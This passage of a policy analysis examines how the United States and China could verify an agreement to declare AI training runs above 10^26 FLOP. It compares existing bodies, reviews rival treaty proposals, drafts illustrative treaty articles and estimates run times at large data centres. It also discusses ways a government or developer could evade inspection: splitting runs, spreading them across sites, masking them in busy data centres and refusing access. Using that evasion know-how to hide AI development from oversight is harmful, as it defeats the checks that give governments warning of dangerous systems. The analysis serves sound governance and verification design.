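| OECD | Can collect and publish reports | Policy analysts, no inspectors | Only the US is a member | Runs the G7 scheme | A common reporting form |
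| Network of AI institutes | None over developers | Borrows its members' testers | Only the US is a member | First guidance in 2026 | Shared test methods |
| UK institute | Relies on developers' cooperation | Well funded and technically strong | China may see it as a US ally | Several years of model testing | Testing with a developer's consent |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Skilled but small | Belongs to one side | Tests before release | Testing US models |
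| China's AI safety association | No known power to inspect | Links leading Chinese institutions | Belongs to one side | Mostly exchanges | Contact point and joint research |
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary standards | Experts from members and industry | Both countries take part | Published an AI management standard in 2023 | Definitions and record formats |
| ITU | Telecommunications mandate | Telecoms engineers | Both are members | Standards and radio frequencies | Technical standards for data links |
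| UN scientific panel | Advice only | 40 part-time experts | US opposed the appointments | New | Public scientific assessments |
| Private evaluators | Whatever a contract gives them | Strong testers in small teams | Most of the best known are American or British | Work for developers, not treaties | Testing under contract |

### What an existing body could start now

Existing bodies could already do the tasks that don't require forced access. ISO and IEC could define what counts as a training run and how data centres should record chip use. The network could publish test procedures that Chinese institutes could adopt without joining. The OECD or a university could maintain the public database.

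The national institutes could also test models by agreement. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which an inspector sees the activity, from indirect verification, in which the inspector checks a national regulator's work. CAISSI and a Chinese institute could each test their own country's models by an agreed procedure, with observers from the other country. A government could still submit a weaker model in place of the real one, so this arrangement would suit an agreement to share test results much better than a ban on dangerous models.

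Counting declared chips is the most demanding job that could begin soon. The method is ready, but no public body has the mandate, staff and access to do it. A commercial inspection company from a third country might be able to, though this option has had little attention. Such companies already check cargo for governments, and counting serial numbers is closer to that work than to AI research. The US and Chinese governments would have to pay, vet and indemnify the company, and exempt its work from sanctions. Alternatively, their own officials could count the chips together.

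No existing body could currently do the following:

- find hidden data centres without help from national intelligence agencies;
- prove from inside a rival's data centre that a training run stayed below a limit, without seeing the developer's secrets;
- certify that a model is safe;
- compel a developer in both countries to hand over logs after an incident;
- set a threshold that Washington and Beijing had promised to obey.

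The first three gaps are largely technical, and a new organisation would face them too. The last two depend on political consent, which the two governments could give immediately.

### Rival proposals for who should verify

The simplest response is to create a new agency. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, has a draft treaty that would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its drafters note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use the IAEA because the agency already existed, and that AI has no equivalent. All parties would meet at least once a year to set policy and the budget. A council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members would approve surprise inspections by majority vote.

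This would give inspectors a clear mandate and prevent either the United States or China from blocking an inspection on its own. That is also the main reason to doubt that either would sign, since each would have only one of fifteen votes on whether foreigners could enter its most sensitive laboratories. The agency would also depend on compulsory dues, the system that has left the IAEA short of money.

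The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved away from this design in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. Both countries would verify compliance largely by their own means, including their intelligence agencies, so that each could satisfy itself. A joint technical body would coordinate the work.

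The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring starting at 10^22. It also prohibits holding more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule leaves very little room for a secret run. It would also bring inspectors to many sites, because 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025 and a well-funded university laboratory may own that many.

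MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 says the council would decide by unanimous consent. This is safe for approving a training run, because inspectors from both countries have to agree and a deadlock means the run does not go ahead, but it could be disastrous for surprise inspections. The summary lists approving these inspections among the council's functions, so the accused government could veto a visit to its own site unless the detailed procedure provides otherwise. Similar deadlocks crippled the inspection commission in Korea. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both governments voted to stop it.

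MIRI's design suits two rivals better than a large agency would. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI needs an international institution, but they observe that institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to cooperate. MIRI's design would still require a new technical body to track chips, monitor training and control research. That body would need a large staff even if the intelligence agencies did the searching.

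Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give the existing network of safety institutes oversight of audits above a computation threshold, with authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This was attractive in March 2025 because the institutes already had the testers and could begin some of the work at once. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had expected the same network to grow into an international agency, first running joint evaluations and eventually trying out inspections of data centres.

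The network is no longer a plausible regulator. Since the proposal was made, it has dropped "safety" from its name and now concentrates on the science of measurement. It has no Chinese member, so it could not enforce a halt to training in Shanghai. Even if China joined, each institute would need authority under its own country's law to stop a company. The tests also cannot yet show reliably when a pause is necessary. The proposal is still a good guide to how national institutes might divide the testing.

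A fourth group would develop methods that both sides trust before choosing an institution. Shih and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, describe three complementary ways to check a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discuss how the US and China could develop the technology together. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support similar work, on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

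For checking training runs, this is the most convincing position, because whatever its voting rules, a body can't check them without the right instruments. Joint research also commits neither government to a limit. But it is hard to find a place to test the methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using US export controls, which need location checks anyway. That would produce experience quickly, but Chinese engineers might reasonably distrust a device first designed to enforce American restrictions on China. Two small test sites, one in each country and open to both teams, would take longer to arrange but be more persuasive. Inspectors already know how to count declared chips, so the need for research doesn't justify delaying that.

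The most cautious position is to keep US–China talks on AI safety separate from any bargaining over limits. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" and calls it modest and pragmatic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the wider competition over chips, companies and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. If officials had to negotiate inspections before they could warn each other about a dangerous model, they might end up with neither the inspections nor the warnings.

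Such talks have some common ground. According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important. But separate talks cannot reassure a government that suspects the other of cheating, and if dangerous capabilities arrive quickly, there may be no time to add verification later. The two governments could avoid this by running a technical group on verification alongside the safety dialogue, with different officials and a rule that a breakdown in one does not suspend the other.

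## A worked draft for a US–China agreement on large training runs

The following agreement is an invented example that neither government has proposed. It would require the United States and China to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP in advance, accept checks on their declarations, and submit disputes to technical experts. It would not limit how much either side may train.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, examines almost the same bargain in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley argues that a promise to give warning is weaker than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprises less likely and lets both sides keep developing. Daley considers such a promise plausible only while neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting one.

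### The clauses

> Article 1. Each Party shall declare any training run on its territory or by one of its companies if it expects the run to use more than 10^26 FLOP. It shall make the declaration at least 21 days before the run begins. Each Party shall also list every site on its territory with computing power equal to 4,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips. [The Inspectorate] shall report whether the chips, electricity use and operating records at the listed sites are consistent with the declarations. It shall not decide whether a Party has broken this Agreement.

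Article 1 asks the body only for facts, and its name stays blank for lack of an obvious candidate.

An annex would have to define a training run and say how to count FLOP. Article II of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good starting point. Its definition of a training run covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. The annex should add these stages together. Otherwise, a developer could split a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in half and declare neither part. The draft treaty also counts operations either in a standard 16-bit number format or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. This matters because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

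The cut-off of 4,000 chips comes from the same arithmetic. Even in the 8-bit format, a site of that size would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% of its capacity. Several smaller sites could still share a run, and inspectors would probably miss it.

The clause covers companies as well as territory because developers train models abroad. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s by December 2026. The United States would have to declare a large run there, but inspectors would need the Emirates' permission to visit.

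> Article 2. From the date of signature, each Party shall use its best endeavours to ensure that [the Inspectorate] accepts and performs the tasks in Article 1. At a minimum, each Party shall send it a written request within 14 days and answer each of its drafts within 21 days.

The starting date is the most important part of this clause. Under Article 3, the agreement takes effect only once the body accepts, so a duty to seek that acceptance would be useless if it began at the same time. Treaty law lets governments apply part of a treaty before the rest is in force if they agree to.

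> Article 3. This Agreement enters into force when both Parties have approved it under their own law and [the Inspectorate] and [the Institution] have accepted their tasks in writing. If either body has not accepted within 180 days of signature, its acceptance is no longer required for entry into force and Article 8 applies. Articles 2 and 5 apply from signature.

Treaties rarely wait for outsiders to act, but there is precedent. The *Softwood Lumber Agreement* was to take effect only after companies and associations with more than 60% of US lumber production, and at least one union, had filed letters supporting it. The condition in this draft has a 180-day limit because without one the body's board could veto the whole agreement. A government that had changed its mind could then quietly block the agreement by lobbying the board.

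> Article 4. Each Party shall admit inspectors to a listed site within 24 hours of a request. The Party may cover equipment and limit inspectors to the chips, meters, seals and records in Annex B, but it shall not interrupt the computers' work or alter any record. It shall keep those records for 180 days. A Party that refuses a visit on national security grounds shall, within the same 24 hours, offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

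Annex B could borrow a method from the lumber agreement, which called for its two governments to compare monthly totals for each region and exchange details about particular exporters only if the totals did not match. Inspectors could first check a site's total chip-hours and electricity use against the declarations, and ask for the records of individual jobs only if the figures did not match.

> Article 5. A panel of three technical experts shall serve for three years. Each Party shall name one expert within 30 days of signature. Within 45 days of signature, the Parties shall agree on a chair who is a national of neither. If any seat is empty after those 45 days, for whatever reason, [the president of a third country's academy of sciences] shall fill it within 10 days of a request by either Party. If the president does not, [the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration] shall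 fill it within a further 10 days. The same two offices shall fill later vacancies.

If a government asks promptly, the panel is complete by day 65, well before the 180 days in Article 3 run out. The first appointer is a scientist because the experts will judge chips and logs rather than law. Both offices should agree by letter before the governments sign.

> Article 6. [The Permanent Court of Arbitration] shall administer challenges under Article 9. It shall forward each notice to the other Party and the experts within two hours, and it shall not judge whether a challenge is admissible.

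China boycotted the South China Sea case, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) administered, but later accepted the PCA's Secretary-General as the appointer of last resort in the RCEP trade agreement. The two-hour limit would require someone on duty at night, so the negotiators should ask whether the PCA can provide this before they put the limit in the text. Because the draft gives the PCA two roles, one refusal could remove both the administrator and the second appointer.

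> Article 7. By 1 December each year, each Party shall deposit half of the next year's agreed budget with [the Institution], and half of whatever is needed to maintain a six-month reserve. The three experts shall receive the same fee, whoever appointed them.

The budget has to include a retainer for the experts, who must be available within hours and may have nothing to do for months.

> Article 8. If [the Inspectorate] has not accepted its tasks within 180 days of signature, or stops performing them for seven days in a row, officials of both Parties shall carry them out together until [the Inspectorate] or [a substitute] takes over. If the officials disagree, each side shall report separately to the experts. If [the Institution] fails in the same way, [a second institution] shall replace it. If a Party refuses for seven days to admit the joint officials, the other Party may suspend its own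 declarations until the refusing Party admits them.

This is a faster version of the staged fallback for an inspectorate. The separate reports are meant to avoid a deadlock like the one in Korea.

### How quickly a run can finish

An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 of them perform 1.98 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 5.05 million seconds, or 58 days. If the lumber agreement's 317-day timetable started on the same day as the run, it would end more than eight months after the run did. Even the agreement's 60-day procedure for follow-up cases would end slightly after the run.

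A cluster of 50,000 chips is now small. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Texas site had the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s on 1 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates 818,000 for a site in Indiana, and its *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 for one in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, with about 130,000, is the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's comparison of computing capacity.

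| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Runs it could complete in 317 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 50,000 | 58 | 5 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 36 | 8 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 130,000 | 22 | 14 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 3.6 | 88 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 2.9 | 110 |

These times assume that a whole site works on one run, which may not be true, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's figures for power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the computing estimate for Abilene had the same error, its time would be two to four days. In the 8-bit format, Abilene's time would be about 34 hours.

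The problem will probably get worse. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That much capacity would reach 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours.

Much of the research on verification assumes slower runs. Baker and colleagues, for example, set out to verify the use of thousands of chips over several months.

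A higher threshold would take longer to reach, but the delay would be much longer in China. At 10^27 FLOP, Abilene would need 29 days and Horinger almost a year, so nearly all the declarations would come from the United States. The 10^26 threshold already affects the two countries unequally. Epoch AI put the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 according to Scher and colleagues. But China has enough chips for larger runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a national total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them serving users or idle at any given moment.

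### The fast track

> Article 9.
>
> 1. Either Party may challenge a declaration, or allege an undeclared run, by a notice that names the site and the dates. Each Party may do so up to four times a year.
> 2. Within six hours of receiving the notice, the other Party shall secure all records of the site for those dates, including saved copies of any model. It shall send [the Institution] a code that would reveal any later change to them.
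> 3. Within 72 hours of the notice, the experts shall issue an interim finding that the records are consistent with the declarations, that they are inconsistent, or that the experts cannot tell. They shall give a final report within 30 days.
> 4. A declared run that has not begun shall wait for the interim finding. A declared run that has begun may continue, unless the experts find it inconsistent with its declaration or the Party withholds access or records. A run stopped on either ground may resume once the Party has corrected the declaration or provided what it withheld.
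> 5. An undeclared run shall stop as soon as the experts find that it exists, and may resume once the Party has declared it. If the run has already ended, the Party shall supply the missing declaration within 14 days and shall begin no other declared run until it has done so.

The 21 days of notice solve most of the timing problem for honest declarations. Inspectors can count the chips and check the meters in the first ten days. If the other government challenges the declaration by day 14, the experts answer by day 17, four days before training begins. Developers plan runs of this size well ahead, so the wait should cause them little trouble.

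An undeclared run is much harder to catch. Abilene could reach 10^26 FLOP in 69 hours, but the experts' finding would come 72 hours after a challenge, which is three hours too late even if the challenge came as soon as the run began. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". This criticism of Article 9 is fair for the largest US sites, but at Horinger a finding after 72 hours would leave more than a month to act.

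A human panel could hardly work much faster, so earlier warning would have to come from equipment. Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for continuous monitoring, with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Annex B could include meters that report every hour. Even these might not raise an alarm at a busy site, because chips that answer customers' questions also use a lot of electricity.

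Paragraph 5 is important because it settles in advance what a government owes for a breach that is already over, which the lumber agreement failed to do. The penalty is mild, but it fits an agreement that produces only information.

Declared runs continue by default because stopping one is expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $17 million a day, although the owner could use the chips for other work during a pause. Limiting the number of challenges prevents abuse better than making the challenger pay for an unfounded pause, because a government might willingly pay $17 million a day to delay its rival.

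There is no technical reason for choosing four. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

Under this draft, no outsider can switch off the chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A switch that could stop a country's largest data centre would also be an obvious target for hackers.

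### Four ways the draft could fail

**If the body's board refuses the task**, neither government is in breach, provided both made a serious effort under Article 2. The condition in Article 3 lapses after 180 days, and officials from the two countries do the checks together under Article 8. If one of the governments voted against the task on the board, the other has a strong complaint, but the experts have no power under Article 9 to hear it. The drafters would have to add an ordinary arbitration clause for disputes about anything except the declarations.

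Direct checks might work better here, since the two sides don't need a neutral body to count chips and read meters if both can see the same racks. Losing the neutral body would matter more at sites in other countries, whose governments might admit an international inspector but not a Chinese official.

**If one state names no expert**, the other can ask the academy's president to fill the seat on day 45, and the panel will be in place by day 65. The absent government may still refuse to recognise the panel, as India did with the Indus court, and the experts will have only the records it chose to hand over. If it withholds the rest, paragraph 4 of Article 9 requires it to stop the run in question. Nobody can force it to, but the other government will at least have a finding to show its allies.

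A purely bilateral arrangement would be worse in this case. If one government left its seats on a joint commission empty, no one else could fill them.

**One state denies access on security grounds.** Article 4 gives it 24 hours to offer an alternative, such as a video inspection or a sealed copy of the meter readings. The host's own officials could also inspect the site, as under the lumber agreement. US customs officials who wanted to check a Canadian mill could ask their Canadian counterparts to visit it, agree with them on what information to collect, and receive the results. That is reasonable between allies, but between rivals the inspectors should at least choose which racks the host's officials examine and watch by video as they do it.

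If the alternative does not answer the question, a disputed run has to stop. It is harder to decide what the experts should infer when a government denies that a run exists. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or define it as a separate, procedural violation. The second option is better for this agreement because a large data centre may also be used for intelligence or military work, so an innocent government could have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The lumber agreement similarly required its tribunals to give "sympathetic consideration" to national secrecy laws before drawing conclusions from a government's silence.

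But a guilty government can use the same excuse and accept the lesser charge. Direct checks between the two governments would not help, because a government that fears exposure to a neutral inspector will fear its rival's officials more. Satellites and intelligence agencies may be the only remaining sources of evidence.

**The body reports that it cannot tell whether a large run took place.** This would probably be the most common failure at the largest sites. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over twelve months, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the computing at Abilene and just over 90% at Horinger. Electricity meters are not precise enough to do this at Abilene and might not be at Horinger.

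Under paragraph 4, a declared run continues if the experts cannot reach a conclusion. The treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires the owner to power off chips that inspectors cannot adequately verify. That rule suits a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. In an agreement on warnings, it would shut down American data centres far more often than Chinese ones because the American ones are larger, and the United States would not sign it.

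The draft should still require more than an inconclusive answer. The experts could give a range, for example that undeclared work at the site came to between 0.2 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a range that included the threshold could lead to three months of closer monitoring. The governments should also agree beforehand on how large a hidden run the checks must be able to detect, and how reliably. Otherwise, as Daley warns, opponents can treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

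Direct checks would do somewhat better in this case, if only because each government could combine them with intelligence that it would never give to an outside body. But if a government based an accusation on that intelligence, the other side would not see the evidence.

### Would either government let outsiders in?

The most obvious objection is that neither government would admit foreigners to its leading AI laboratories. In September 2026, President Trump ruled out opening up US technology because, he said, the United States led by at least a year, according to CBS News. Daley similarly concludes that the leading country gains little from a system of mutual warning if its lead in AI is likely to last.

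One reply is that the inspectors need not enter a laboratory. Under Article 4 they would visit data centres, where they would see chips, meters and records rather than researchers. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and OpenAI uses them. An official chip count would also reveal little more than outsiders already know. Epoch AI has used satellite images, company statements and other public evidence to work out when each of Abilene's eight buildings came into operation, and has done much the same for Horinger.

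Records of what the chips were doing are more sensitive. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are, and that better AI will later extract more from the same data. Declarations also reveal a laboratory's schedule to its rivals. The parties could reduce this problem by declaring a broad range of sizes and a month-long starting period instead of exact sizes and dates.

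Another reply is that inspectors could check narrower claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples that a developer might prove without revealing its model weights or data, such as that a set of chips is only answering users' requests, not training. If inspectors could confirm that claim, they could set aside most of a data centre's work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is testing part of the method on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. These experiments are sensible, but a rack is far smaller than a site the size of Abilene, and nobody has shown that such a system can protect its secrets from a determined state.

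Joint teams are the third possibility. They seem less acceptable than a neutral body, since they would bring in the people from whom each side most wants to protect its secrets. But each government would get the same access it gave. One precedent is the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo cites it as an inspiration.

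The objection is strong enough to rule out detailed audits of training at the leading US sites for now. It is much weaker against counting chips, so joint teams could begin a trial at one site in each country while the governments look for an outside body. Abilene and Horinger would be an awkward pair because they differ in size, so the United States might prefer to offer an older, smaller site.

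Even a trial would require Washington to want something from it, and Trump's confidence in the US lead suggests that it currently does not. The Carnegie Endowment proposes a smaller exchange: the two governments would share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. This would not require inspectors, but neither government would learn what the other was training.
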